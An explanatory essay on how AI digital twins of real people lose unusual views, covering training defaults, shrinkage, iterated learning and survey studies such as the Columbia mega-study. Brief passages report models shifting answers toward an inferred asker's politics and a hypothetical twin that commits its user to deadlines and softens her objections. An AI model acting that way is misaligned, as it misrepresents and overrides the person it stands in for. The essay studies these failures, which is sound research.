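# How AI models of particular people lose their unusual and minority views

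## What a person-specific model is and how its views can change

A person-specific model is an AI model set up to answer, speak or act as one real person would. The builder normally starts with a general language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude (the underlying model), and adds material about the person, such as interviews, survey answers or years of messages. Many papers call the result a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines the twin's task as answering new questions as that person would.

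A person-specific model differs from both a personalised assistant and a simulation of a group. An assistant that remembers its user's diet is a tool fitted to the user, whereas *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) uses "personal agent" to mean a system that replicates the user's own voice and reasoning. Researchers also ask models to answer as, say, a 45-year-old nurse from Texas, in order to estimate how such people answer in general. This kind of group simulation can succeed even if it gets every unusual member of the group wrong. *AI YOU Town* (2026) distinguishes it from the simulation of a real individual, whose preferences develop over time.

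Ruth, an invented example, is a committed environmentalist who has campaigned for rivers and peat bogs for twenty years. She opposes wind farms because their access roads drain the bogs, and she distrusts one vaccine that most people accept. She has a model that answers her post and sits in for her at meetings of a conservation trust. The model could lose both of these unusual views, for somewhat different reasons. Whether a model should preserve a false or harmful conviction is a separate question.

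### How a language model comes by its default positions

The underlying model gives an answer about wind farms even when nobody has specified a person such as Ruth. This answer is its default position, and it comes from two stages of training.

In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. According to Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) in *The Persona Selection Model*, predicting what a forum poster will write next requires some representation of the poster, so the model learns to simulate a great many characters. It can continue a letter against wind farms, for example. In post-training, developers train the model further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and reinforce the replies they prefer. On Marks and colleagues' account, this mostly refines one of these characters, which then answers the user.

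In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three open models to play 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activations to see how the Assistant compares with other characters. The main direction of variation ran from fantastical or theatrical roles to Assistant-like ones. The default Assistant was most similar to "generalist" and "interpreter", while "zealot" was among the least similar roles in two of the three models. These results concern character and manner, not views on subjects such as wind farms, but they suggest that a campaigner with fixed convictions is some distance from the model's usual character.

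A model's opinions come partly from its post-training examples. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took US survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They built eleven training sets in which one group's answer made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10 percentage points, and trained three small models on them. A training set that leaned one way produced a model that leaned further the same way. This happened under all five sequences of training methods when the models answered directly, but reasoning before answering removed much of the excess. The lean also spread, more weakly, to questions outside the training set. So a 70–30 split in the examples can produce a more lopsided split in the model's answers, and the model's default position need not match the average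 opinion of the people behind the data.

A model's default views can also shift depending on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models on thirty highly partisan survey questions, with the asker introduced as an ordinary American, a student or a retiree. These neutral introductions hardly changed the answers, but a cue that the asker was conservative shifted them about thirteen times as far as the most influential neutral introduction did. Measurements of a model's default therefore need to account for who the question seems to come from.

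### Three ways of building the model

The easiest way to make this general system imitate Ruth is to describe her in the prompt, the text that the model receives before each question. This description, called a persona, can be a paragraph, the transcript of a two-hour interview, or the answers to a 500-question survey. The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) do not change.

A second method, called retrieval-augmented generation, keeps Ruth's letters and messages in a searchable store. When someone asks a question, software finds the few passages that most resemble it and adds them to the prompt. The method works only as well as the search. If a question about "the Hollin Moss investment" fails to match Ruth's old letter about turbines there, the letter is left out of the prompt and the model gives the default position instead.

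Fine-tuning goes further and continues the training on Ruth's own words, which changes the weights.

These methods seem to capture different parts of a person. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the same small underlying model to build several versions of one volunteer from ten years of private messages. They then asked seven acquaintances to rank the answers by how plausibly they came from the volunteer. Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter, while retrieval and memory helped more with opinions and preferences. Combining methods worked best overall, though the acquaintances still picked the volunteer's real answers more often than any model's.

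In one of their examples, the volunteer was asked to choose between big cities and small ones and chose big cities. The version with fine-tuning alone replied that both had their appeal and asked the question back. One volunteer and thirty opinion questions are thin evidence, but this kind of failure could be hard to notice. A model fine-tuned to imitate Ruth could sound exactly like her while finding much to say on both sides about wind farms, and her friends would have little reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

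### What counts as erosion

Erosion happens when a captured view moves away from the person's own position even though the person hasn't changed their mind. Suppose Ruth opposes the new wind farm because the roads would drain the bog, and in January her model's answers match her view. By June, after a few hundred exchanges, its answer is that the bog is a real concern but the climate benefits probably outweigh it. Ruth still objects as she did in January.

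Now suppose that the interviews used to build the model never covered vaccines. When asked about the vaccine Ruth distrusts, the model recommends it from the first day onward. The model never reproduced her view, so the view could not have eroded. This is a starting deficit, the part of a person's distinctiveness that the model fails to reproduce even before any conversation or update.

A starting deficit can appear even when the data contains the view. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) reports on a system that compresses a backstory of roughly 200 tokens (word fragments) into a single list of 384 numbers. The compression tends to keep the person's broad political orientation and drop details that conflict with it. Ruth's opposition to wind farms is that kind of detail. Models that receive only a group label have a related problem. In *Emulate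 or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) found that when post-trained models were asked to speak as members of demographic groups, they made the groups differ about twice as much as real survey respondents do. A model told little about Ruth except that she is an environmentalist may well give her the typical environmentalist's support for wind farms.

A study that measures only how a simulated person's values change from the first conversations will not detect values that were missing from the start. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) compared each simulated person's values in the first two conversations with their values across the whole conversation history. By the strict criterion, only 1.9% of personas drifted with GPT-4o as the underlying model and 6.4% with Gemma-4-E4B, yet the simulated society's overall distribution of values was still distorted.

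People also change their minds, and the model should then change too. If Ruth visits a site where the builders laid roads without draining the peat, and she drops her objection, a model that still gives the objection is out of date. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) gives some idea of how common change is. Of its 1,554 sustained patterns of interest, 77% kept being reinforced, 8% were newly emerging and 13% were fading. Convictions like Ruth's may well change more slowly than interests. A legitimate update and erosion can produce identical June answers, and only Ruth can tell them apart, so a study has to go back and ask her. Broad definitions of drift blur this distinction. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) assigns 56 of its 695 cases to "accumulated behavioral drift", which covers departures from the agent's intended role or from what the user currently wants. That category could include an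 agent that stayed the same while its user changed.

The last case to distinguish is loss of expression, in which the model still states the view when asked but no longer acts on it. For example, Ruth's model still responds that it opposes wind farms, but when it drafts the trust's investment plan, it puts a third of the money into turbines.

Some experimental evidence supports a gap of this kind. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked models how people with various traits would behave in a game about trusting a stranger with money, then had the same models play those people. The median rank correlation between forecast and behaviour ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and the wording. The forecasts were about how people behave in general, so this is only indirect evidence about a persona's own convictions.

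Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied a starker case. An agent named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to Paul as someone else after the software stopped resending his description, even though the information about him was still in the conversation history. In a reconstruction, 37 of 40 sessions without the description failed in some way after automated status checks, compared with none of 20 sessions with it. Even after the agents had resumed normal conversation, only 1 of 18 still spoke as Paul when asked who was talking, compared with all 17 in the comparison group. The study tested the agents' identity and not Paul's opinions, but an agent that has stopped speaking as Ruth has no particular reason to act on her views.

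### Where a drifting view goes

An eroding view can move toward the default position, the population average (the mean answer of a human population to the same question), or the view of the interlocutor (the person or model on the other side of the conversation). In Ruth's case, all three lie in the same direction. The underlying model's default position is in favour of wind farms, and most of the public and most of the people who write to her also favour them. A softened answer from her model could therefore be a move toward any of the three.

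Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, offer a way to pull two of these apart. They place opinions on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) and model the shift after each round of discussion as a sum of pulls. Leaving out the decay of each pull over time and two smaller biases, the expected shift is

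shift = α × (interlocutor's view − own view) + β × (attractor − own view)

Here the attractor is the opinion toward which a model's stated views move over repeated exchanges, wherever they start. The coefficient α is the strength of the conversation partner's pull on those views, and β is the strength of the attractor's pull.

If Ruth's model is at −2 on wind farms and a neighbour and the attractor are both at +1, the model shifts by 3α + 3β. A shift of 0.6 in one round means that α and β add up to 0.2, but more conversations with similar neighbours can't show how much belongs to each. Replacing the neighbour with a fellow campaigner at −2 removes the first term and leaves only 3β. If the model still moves by 0.6, the attractor caused all of the original shift, and if it doesn't move, the neighbour did.

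Brockers and colleagues ran the equivalent of this on twelve topics, including climate change and vaccination, pairing every combination of five starting opinions. As a no-persona baseline, they also asked each model for its opinion without assigning it one. In many cases the attractor was close to that baseline answer.

Their equation has no separate term for the population average, so it can't distinguish a pull toward the model's default from a pull toward public opinion. Changing the underlying model helps separate the two, because it changes only the default. Brockers and colleagues did something close to this when they fine-tuned one model on Telegram messages with differing stances on climate change. The attractors moved toward the stances in the messages, which suggests that the pull comes from the model's own training, at least on this topic. For Ruth, the cleanest test would be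 to build her on two underlying models with different defaults and have each version talk to allies as well as opponents.

The term "persona drift" can mislead because papers define it differently. In Lu and colleagues' work, it means that a model moves away from the Assistant persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses it for a model that departs from its assigned role, often by returning toward its default responses.

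### Why it matters, and what standard to apply

Several groups have proposed models that take part in decisions on a person's behalf. In a Google DeepMind project, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned models to represent individuals in a group seeking consensus (*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, 2025). *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) discusses an attempt to predict individual Brazilians' political preferences from 2022 election survey data, with the aim of letting the models stand in for them.

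*Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) treats a team's decision as the average of its representatives' outputs. If Ruth's position is −2 and her only colleague's is +1, the result is −0.5, a mild no. If Ruth's model has shifted to 0, the result is +0.5 and the wind farm goes ahead, though neither person has changed position. In a large electorate, one such shift would barely affect the average, but shifts toward a shared default do not cancel out. If every voter's model moves a quarter of the way to the default, so does the average. Shifts toward the population average are harder to notice because they reduce disagreement without changing the average.

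Negotiation and correspondence carry a further risk, because the person is usually absent. *From Role to Person* (2026) describes a "twin agent" as a stand-in for when the real person is absent, and holds that it should never commit actions on the person's behalf. In Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues' *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026), a hypothetical designer named Maya has a twin that commits her to deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have stated directly. Bonagiri and colleagues add that the softened messages can change how future training data represents her. The weakened objections would then count as evidence of what she thinks.

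A model still shouldn't be required to repeat itself perfectly. People give somewhat different answers when surveyed twice on the same question, and *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) points out that a user's behaviour may be internally inconsistent. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, proposes matching the distribution of responses a person might give, given their history and the situation. By that standard, Ruth's model may be gruff one day and patient the next, and it may concede a point in an argument if Ruth would have conceded it too.

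This requires a measure of how much the model's answers ordinarily vary. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), which deals with agents whose underlying model gets replaced, counts a change as drift only when it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the same set-up. If Ruth's model, asked twenty times in January, gives answers between −2 and −1, then a single −1 in June is no evidence of drift, but twenty June answers centred on 0 are good evidence of it. The rule can miss small shifts that all go in the same direction, a pattern that random variation is unlikely to produce. If a model's answers to fifty different questions have each moved slightly toward the default, it could pass the test on every question and still have become noticeably less like Ruth.

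## Why limited data and repeated updates pull views toward the average

A model of a particular person can lose part of a view when it is first built (a starting deficit) and more of it over later updates (erosion), and both losses can have the same cause. When there is little evidence about a person, the guess that is most accurate on average leans toward what people generally think, which causes the largest errors for people who think something else. If each new version of the model learns from the previous version's answers, the loss recurs at every update and compounds.

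### Guessing a view from a few answers

Suppose someone building a model of Ruth wants to place her views on wind farms on a scale from 1 (strongly for) to 7 (strongly against). In this invented example, the population averages 4 with a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1, so about two-thirds of people score between 3 and 5. Before seeing any of Ruth's answers, the builder can assume only that she comes from this population. Statisticians call this starting assumption a prior.

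Each relevant answer from Ruth is a noisy clue to her view. Her mood and the wording of the question both matter, and some answers bear on wind farms only indirectly. Say that the noise has a variance of 4, so a single answer typically misses her real view by about two points. The best guess from n answers is then

estimate = w × (average of her answers) + (1 − w) × (prior mean)

w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance / n)

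"Best" here means the smallest expected squared error, assuming that views and noise both follow a bell curve. With four answers, w = 1 / (1 + 4/4) = 0.5, so the estimate is halfway between the average of Ruth's answers and the population mean. If her answers average 7, the estimate is 5.5. If her neighbour Tom's answers average 4.5, his estimate is 4.25. The formula removes half of each person's difference from the mean, which is a quarter of a point for Tom and one and a half points for Ruth.

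| Relevant answers (n) | Weight (w) | Estimate for Tom (4.5) | Estimate for Ruth (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4.25 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 4.45 | 6.7 |

With no relevant answers (n = 0), the estimate is the prior mean. This can happen even when the builder has plenty of data on other topics. For example, a builder with five hundred of a person's letters about peat may still have none of their answers about vaccines.

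*Synthetic Personalities* gives a rough picture of the n = 0 case. The study built models of 500 German survey respondents and also ran one underlying model with an empty description in place of each person's data. This empty version had an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.76 for the same model with each person's full record. A model can score quite well without any data about a person because many people give the common answer. Adding data helped most on the questions that the empty version got wrong most often. Between basic demographics and the full record, accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points on the hardest third of questions and 2.2 points on the easiest third. We would expect this pattern from the formula, although the hard questions also had more room for improvement.

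### Why the average improves and the outlier loses

The pull toward the mean is called shrinkage. Efron (2023), in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, describes it as a deliberate bias that improves estimates for the group as a whole.

If the builder uses the average of four answers unadjusted, the expected squared error is 4/4 = 1 for everybody. With shrinkage, the remaining noise contributes 0.5² × 1 = 0.25, and the pull toward the mean contributes the square of its size. The pull adds about 0.06 for Tom, for a total of 0.31, and 1.5² = 2.25 for Ruth, for a total of 2.5. The average error over the whole population is 0.5, half of what it is without shrinkage. Estimates improve for about 92% of people and get worse for everyone more than 1.73 points from the mean.

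A simulation in Efron (2010), *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, shows the same trade-off. Nine of its ten true values lay between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth was 4. The James–Stein estimator, which uses the data to set the amount of shrinkage, cut the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 over 1,000 runs. It improved the estimates of the first nine values but nearly doubled the error for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04.

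Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied the same weighting to 1,394 real people who had scored chatbot replies from 0 to 100. The study estimated how each person used the scale, not what opinions they held. Shrinkage lowered the error on held-out scores by 8.58% compared with one fit for everybody, and it beat a separate fit for each person in 77.3% of cases. It was worthwhile only with at least five ratings per person, and with around three it did worse than ignoring the individual. Raj warns that shrinkage pulls people with few ratings hardest toward the mean. If those people come disproportionately from underrepresented groups, the method will hide how those groups differ from the average.

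The shrunken estimate is still much better for Ruth than a guess of 4 made without personal data. Its squared error is 2.5, compared with 9 for the guess. The remaining error comes from having too few relevant answers and using a rule that minimizes average error.

A version of shrinkage described in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* could protect her by limiting how far any estimate can move from the individual's own data. Early in the 1970 baseball season, Roberto Clemente had 18 hits in 45 attempts, an average of .400. Ordinary shrinkage predicted .294 for the rest of the season, the limited version predicted .334, and he actually hit .346. In that example, the limit reduces the overall improvement by only about 10%.

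### How loosely the formula fits a language model

The formula describes an ideal learner that combines its prior and its evidence by the rules of probability. A language model doesn't calculate w when it answers as Ruth, and *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) cautions that neural networks are far from being such learners. A language model may ignore four clear statements or exaggerate one vivid remark.

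The prior is also harder to identify. In the example it's the population average, but a language model's prior is its default position, which can be quite different. If the model has information about Ruth, its prior may instead be its estimate for people like her. Statisticians do something similar when they shrink a patient's kidney score toward the typical score for the patient's age. This usually helps, but it can make the estimate worse for a person with an incongruous view, one that is unlikely given the rest of what is known about her. Suppose environmentalists average 2 on the wind-farm scale and w is still 0.5. Given the information that Ruth is an environmentalist, a model would put her at 4.5, which is less accurate than the 5.5 it would give without it, even though the information is true and relevant.

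The strength of the pull toward the average also depends on the shape of the prior. Extreme values are very rare under a bell curve, so it pulls them in strongly. Efron compared two estimates for a gene with an observed score of 4, in a study of 6,033 genes. A bell-shaped prior gave 0.90, while a more flexible one, fitted to the same data, gave 2.56. Similarly, if a language model has learned that a small group of peat campaigners firmly opposes wind farms, its estimate for Ruth might stay close to 7.

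Some evidence also counts against a simple shrinkage account. Shrunken estimates should vary less than people's real views. In the example, their standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.71, compared with 1 for the population. But two of the three underlying models in *Synthetic Personalities* produced answers about as varied as the real respondents' (ratios of 0.99 and 1.07), and only the third model's answers were clearly less varied (0.88). Similar variation doesn't mean that the models gave the unusual views to the right people. The best correlation between the models' answers and the respondents' was 0.59, so a model could be exaggerating some people's views and flattening others'. The formula gives a good reason to expect a pull toward the prior, but I wouldn't use it to predict the size of that pull in a particular model.

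### How repeated updates compound the loss

Shrinkage alone doesn't make a view fade over time. If the builder keeps Ruth's four answers and repeats the calculation a hundred times, the estimate is 5.5 every time.

The loss compounds when a new version of the model learns from the old version's answers as if Ruth had given them. The first version's answers average 5.5. The second version learns from four of those answers and applies the prior again, so its answers average 4.75. The third version's answers average about 4.4. The average keeps falling because every version counts the population's views again, while Ruth's own answers were used only once, at the start.

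Cognitive scientists call this process iterated learning and first studied it to explain how languages change as each generation learns from the last. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) showed in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* that a chain of ideal learners with the same prior eventually produces beliefs that reflect only that prior, whatever the first learner saw. Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013) calculated how fast this happens in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information*. For a single quantity, such as a position on the wind-farm scale, each round multiplies the expected deviation from the prior mean by a constant, the weight w from the shrinkage formula, where n is now the number of answers one learner passes to the next.

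More generally, if each update keeps a fraction r of the person's deviation, then after n updates the fraction left is

rⁿ

Here n is the number of updates, not answers. If r is 0.98, one update would move Ruth's model by only 0.06 of a point, too little to notice amid the ordinary variation in its answers. After 50 updates, though, only about 36% of the deviation would remain (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). A model that started at 7 would be at about 5.1, and one that started at 5.5 because of a starting deficit would be at about 4.5. With the invented variances above, an ideal learner would need 196 answers from its predecessor at every update for r to be 0.98. With four answers, r would be 0.5.

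The equation that Brockers and colleagues fitted to debates between models reduces to the same form, with r = 1 − β, when the debate partner exerts no pull. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) also apply iterated learning to language models trained on their own output. They call the link a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence.

Griffiths and colleagues tested their prediction on 135 people, who learned how one quantity depended on another. The first person in each chain saw points on a falling line, and everyone after that learned from the previous person's answers. People generally find rising lines easier to learn. When each person trained on only four examples, all five chains switched to a rising line, after one to ten people. With 40 training trials, three of five chains still had the falling line after eleven people. It made no clear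 difference whether the 40 trials were all distinct or repeated the same four examples ten times.

So passing on more information slowed the change, at least in people. But the chains tended to flip suddenly from one line to the other, whereas rⁿ declines smoothly. A person-specific model might likewise keep a view through many updates and then lose it all at once.

### How the original record limits the loss

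The builder can include some of Ruth's original answers in every update. If they make up a share a of the material, the deviation changes like this:

new deviation = a × original deviation + (1 − a) × r × current deviation

The loss then stops at a resting point, where the original answers restore as much as the update removes. Setting the new deviation equal to the current one gives the fraction of the original deviation that survives:

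a / (1 − (1 − a) × r)

If r is 0.98 and a is 0.1, about 85% of the deviation remains, so a model that started at 7 ends up at about 6.5. If a is 0.01, about 34% remains and the model ends up at about 5. To keep half of the deviation, the share a must be about 2%, roughly the same as the loss per update.

Whalen, Maurits and colleagues (2014) point out in *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* that a chain of learners need not converge to the prior if the learners also receive data from outside the chain. They describe earlier research on people in which Beppu and Griffiths mixed outside data with examples from the previous learner, without marking which was which. Learners at the end of the chain did no better than someone who had seen only the outside data. When each learner instead passed on a full set of beliefs, including how strongly the evidence supported each one, later learners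 eventually reached the truth.

For Ruth, this suggests that the number of her own answers in each update matters more than their share of the total. If 20 of an update's 196 answers are hers, an ideal learner that can't tell her answers from those generated by earlier versions keeps 20 / (20 + 4) ≈ 0.83 of her deviation in the long run. (The recursion gives 0.85 because it doesn't shrink the original answers.) The learner would keep the same fraction if it started afresh from her 20 answers, so the material from earlier versions adds no information about her view.

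### What the theory assumes and predicts

These calculations assume that r stays constant, but it probably varies with the topic and the amount of material in each update. It may also change when the builder switches to a new underlying model, which also brings a new prior. Some updates might exaggerate a view, which would make r greater than 1.

They also assume that Ruth supplies no new evidence. If she corrects her model every month, her corrections keep it close to her views, as the original record would, and do so better if she has changed her mind.

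The last assumption is that a view can be represented by a single number. Ruth objects to the access roads and the drained peat. If a model of her stayed at 7 but replaced that reason with a complaint about the scenery, the equations would show no loss.

Even so, the theory makes two testable predictions. The first is that loss grows with distance from the prior. With r at 0.98, 50 updates should move Tom's model by about 0.3 of a point and Ruth's by about 1.9, if both started out accurate. It would count against the theory if moderate and extreme views moved by the same number of points, or if only the moderate views moved. The prediction is weaker for a flexible prior, which can preserve some extreme views.

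Tests of this effect can overstate it. People who give an extreme answer on one survey tend to give a milder one the next time, because part of the first answer was noise. A study that picks extreme respondents from a single survey and compares them with their models will therefore find some apparent loss even if the models are perfect. Surveying the same people twice shows how much of the difference comes from noise.

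The second prediction is that original data slows the loss and eventually stops it. The more of the person's own answers each update includes, the further from the prior the view should settle. The recursion would be wrong if original data made no difference, or if the view still fell all the way to the prior. A short study could easily miss the effect of a small share. With 1% original data and r at 0.98, 0.48 of the deviation is left after 50 updates, compared to 0.36 without original data. After 200 updates, the figures are 0.34 and 0.02.

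## Surveys that compare people with their own models

Researchers can measure a starting deficit by putting the same new questions to a person and to that person's model.

### The Columbia mega-study

A group at Columbia University ran a large test of this kind in two steps. First, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans four times for *Twin-2K-500*. Over the first three rounds, each person answered 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, including some from classic experiments on decision-making. The fourth round repeated 88 questions, and people's second answers matched their first with an average accuracy of 81.7%. This test-retest consistency is a rough standard for judging the models.

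In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then recruited 1,784 of these people for 19 new studies. They preregistered the studies, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a news article or apply for a job. For each person, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 the full record of earlier answers, about 128,000 characters long, and asked it the questions the person had answered in the new studies. They also ran the model with only 14 demographic answers per person, and with no personal information (the no-persona baseline).

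Their first measure was accuracy:

accuracy = 1 − (average size of the error / range of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and their model answers 4, the model scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83, because the scale has a range of 6.

The second measure was the correlation across people, which shows, for each question, whether the people who gave higher answers also have models that gave higher answers. It is 1 if the models' answers rise and fall exactly in line with the people's, and 0 if the two show no tendency to rise or fall together.

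| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | about 0 |

By the first measure, 500 answers about a person were worth very little. They raised accuracy by 0.014 over no information, and the difference between the full record and demographics alone was small enough to be chance. Correlation more than doubled, but from a very low level. (The no-persona baseline scores above zero because some people saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version.)

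### Why accuracy can look high

Suppose 100 people rate their opposition to wind farms from 1 to 7. Thirty answer 3, thirty answer 4, thirty answer 5, and ten, including Ruth, answer 7. A model that answers 4 for everybody is off by one point for sixty people and by three points for the ten strong opponents. Its average error is 0.9 points on a scale that spans six, so its accuracy is 0.85. The model gets this fairly high score without using any information about individual people, and it is wrong about everyone with an unusual view.

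Correlation reveals this model's flaw, because answers that never vary can't track differences between people. Peng and colleagues counted the correlation in such cases as zero. But if every model moved exactly halfway from its person's view to the average, the correlation would still be a perfect 1, even though Ruth's firm opposition had become mild.

Giving models a person's full record instead of only demographics can raise correlation much more than accuracy. For one of the 164 outcomes, a rating of how little control people felt they had, correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two people who answer 2 and 4. Models with only demographics might answer 3 for both, while models with the full record might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off in both cases, but the models with the full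 record put the two people in the right order.

A third measure, the spread of the answers, can detect the halfway shift that correlation misses. The models' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The models therefore made people too similar, in addition to matching their ranking only weakly.

### Where the missing views went

Peng and colleagues tested what they call "insufficient individuation" and found that models with the full record answered more like the no-persona baseline than like the people they represented. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers differed from the baseline's by 0.175 on average and from the real people's by 0.252. They were closer still to the answers of models with only demographics, at 0.132.

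This comparison is a somewhat strict test of the models. People's answers contain noise that no model can predict, which adds to the 0.252 but not to the other two distances. Even an ideal learner would fail the test because of shrinkage if it had little relevant evidence. The result therefore shows that the default influenced the model's answers more than the personal record did, but not that the model weighed the record wrongly.

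The default also differed from the population average. The models' mean answer to a question differed from the people's mean by about 0.35 standard deviations, and the full record did not reduce this gap. For example, the models' answers were more accepting of algorithms in hiring than the people's answers were, and expressed more trust in others. If the models had simply moved everyone toward the true average, the means would have matched.

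Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political questions and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. The models were more accurate for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance, and for people with more education and income. Part of the advantage for moderates may arise because model answers that cluster near the middle of a scale are closer to moderates' own answers.

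In an earlier test by Toubia and colleagues, about 45% of the participants supported more deportations of people staying in the United States illegally, while 26% of their models gave answers in support. Even if all of those models belonged to supporters, more than two in five supporters had a model that did not.

Peng and colleagues have kept the mega-study's main figures but changed how they present them. The 2025 version described the correlation as "seemingly low" and stressed that it beat conventional machine learning, which needs additional data. The latest version, titled *Digital Twins Are Funhouse Mirrors*, concludes that the models capture individual thinking only minimally better than the no-persona baseline. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news release for the study's publication in *Science Advances*, follows the later framing. Both descriptions fit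 the data, since the personal record helps the model tell people apart, but not nearly well enough for the model to stand in for one of them.

### A more favourable result from interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, and answered it again two weeks later. The first version of the study reported that models given the interviews reproduced participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

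The latest version repeats the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5 as the underlying model. Accuracy here is the share of questions on which two answers match exactly.

| Source of the answer | Match with the person's first answer |
|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Model with demographics | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
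| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing the models' accuracy by people's own consistency gives a higher score than raw accuracy. The interview models score about 87% on this measure, but giving everybody the most common answer scores about 75%. The gain from personal data is still much larger than in the mega-study. Models given both the interview and survey answers closed two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and people's own consistency.

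Park and colleagues also repeated the individuation test with 200 participants. Models given only demographics agreed with a generic model 75% of the time and with the person they represented 61% of the time. When the models were given the interview and survey answers, they agreed with the generic model 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. The spread of their answers rose from 70% to 87% of the human spread. So a model's default answers don't always outweigh the information it is given about a person.

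The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference from the mega-study. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, and they never showed a model the answer it had to predict. In their interviews, participants still stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. When the same people played games for real money, the interview and survey answers didn't help predict their choices. The average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.29 with those answers, 0.27 with demographics, and 0.28 for guessing the average choice.

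The newer underlying model may have helped too, although Peng and colleagues saw no improvement when they replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Park and two other members of the team co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind. They designed the study and collected the data before founding it, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Correlating across questions or across people

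The two groups also calculated correlation differently, which made their early results look further apart than they were. Peng and colleagues calculated it across different people's answers to the same question. Park and colleagues, in the version of their interview study that Peng and colleagues cite, calculated it across one person's answers to different questions, which produced higher figures.

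Suppose Ruth rates her agreement with five statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Her answers are 7, 6, 7, 1 and 2, and the population averages are 6, 6, 4, 2 and 2. The third statement is that the government should block new wind farms. A model that gives the population averages has a correlation of 0.87 with Ruth's answers, though it misses her view on wind farms by three points. It scores well because nearly everyone agrees with some statements and disagrees with others. A comparison across people on the wind-farm statement would give the same model a score of zero, because it answers 4 for everybody.

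This also happens with real data. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reanalysed the mega-study and correlated each person's answers across questions with their model's answers and with the other participants' average answers. The average correlation was 0.350 for models with full records and 0.415 for the other participants' averages, which contain no information about the person.

The average human answer was also more accurate than the models in all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. One of these was Twin-2K-500, for which Toubia and colleagues had reported that the models were 88% as accurate as people's own second answers. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction, the models were 89% as accurate as those second answers, and the average human answer was 93% as accurate.

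The average shows that a high accuracy score can come entirely from knowing what people in general think. It isn't a practical substitute for a model, because someone has to ask other people the question first, and the models didn't have those answers. Ahn and colleagues found only six studies that had compared models with each participant's answers across several questions, and none had reported the average as a baseline.

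### How much of a person is missing

A low correlation can mean that a model has missed someone's views or that the person answers inconsistently. Ahn and colleagues used the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 to separate the two explanations. They subtracted the average answer to each question from each person's answer, then checked how much of that difference remained when people answered again, typically about four weeks later.

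About 61% of the variance in these deviations was stable, and the rest was noise. Only 6 of those 61 percentage points came from general tendencies, such as giving high answers to everything. The other 55 came from people's responses to particular questions. Ruth's opposition to wind farms would count among these responses, because it doesn't follow from a general tendency to agree or disagree.

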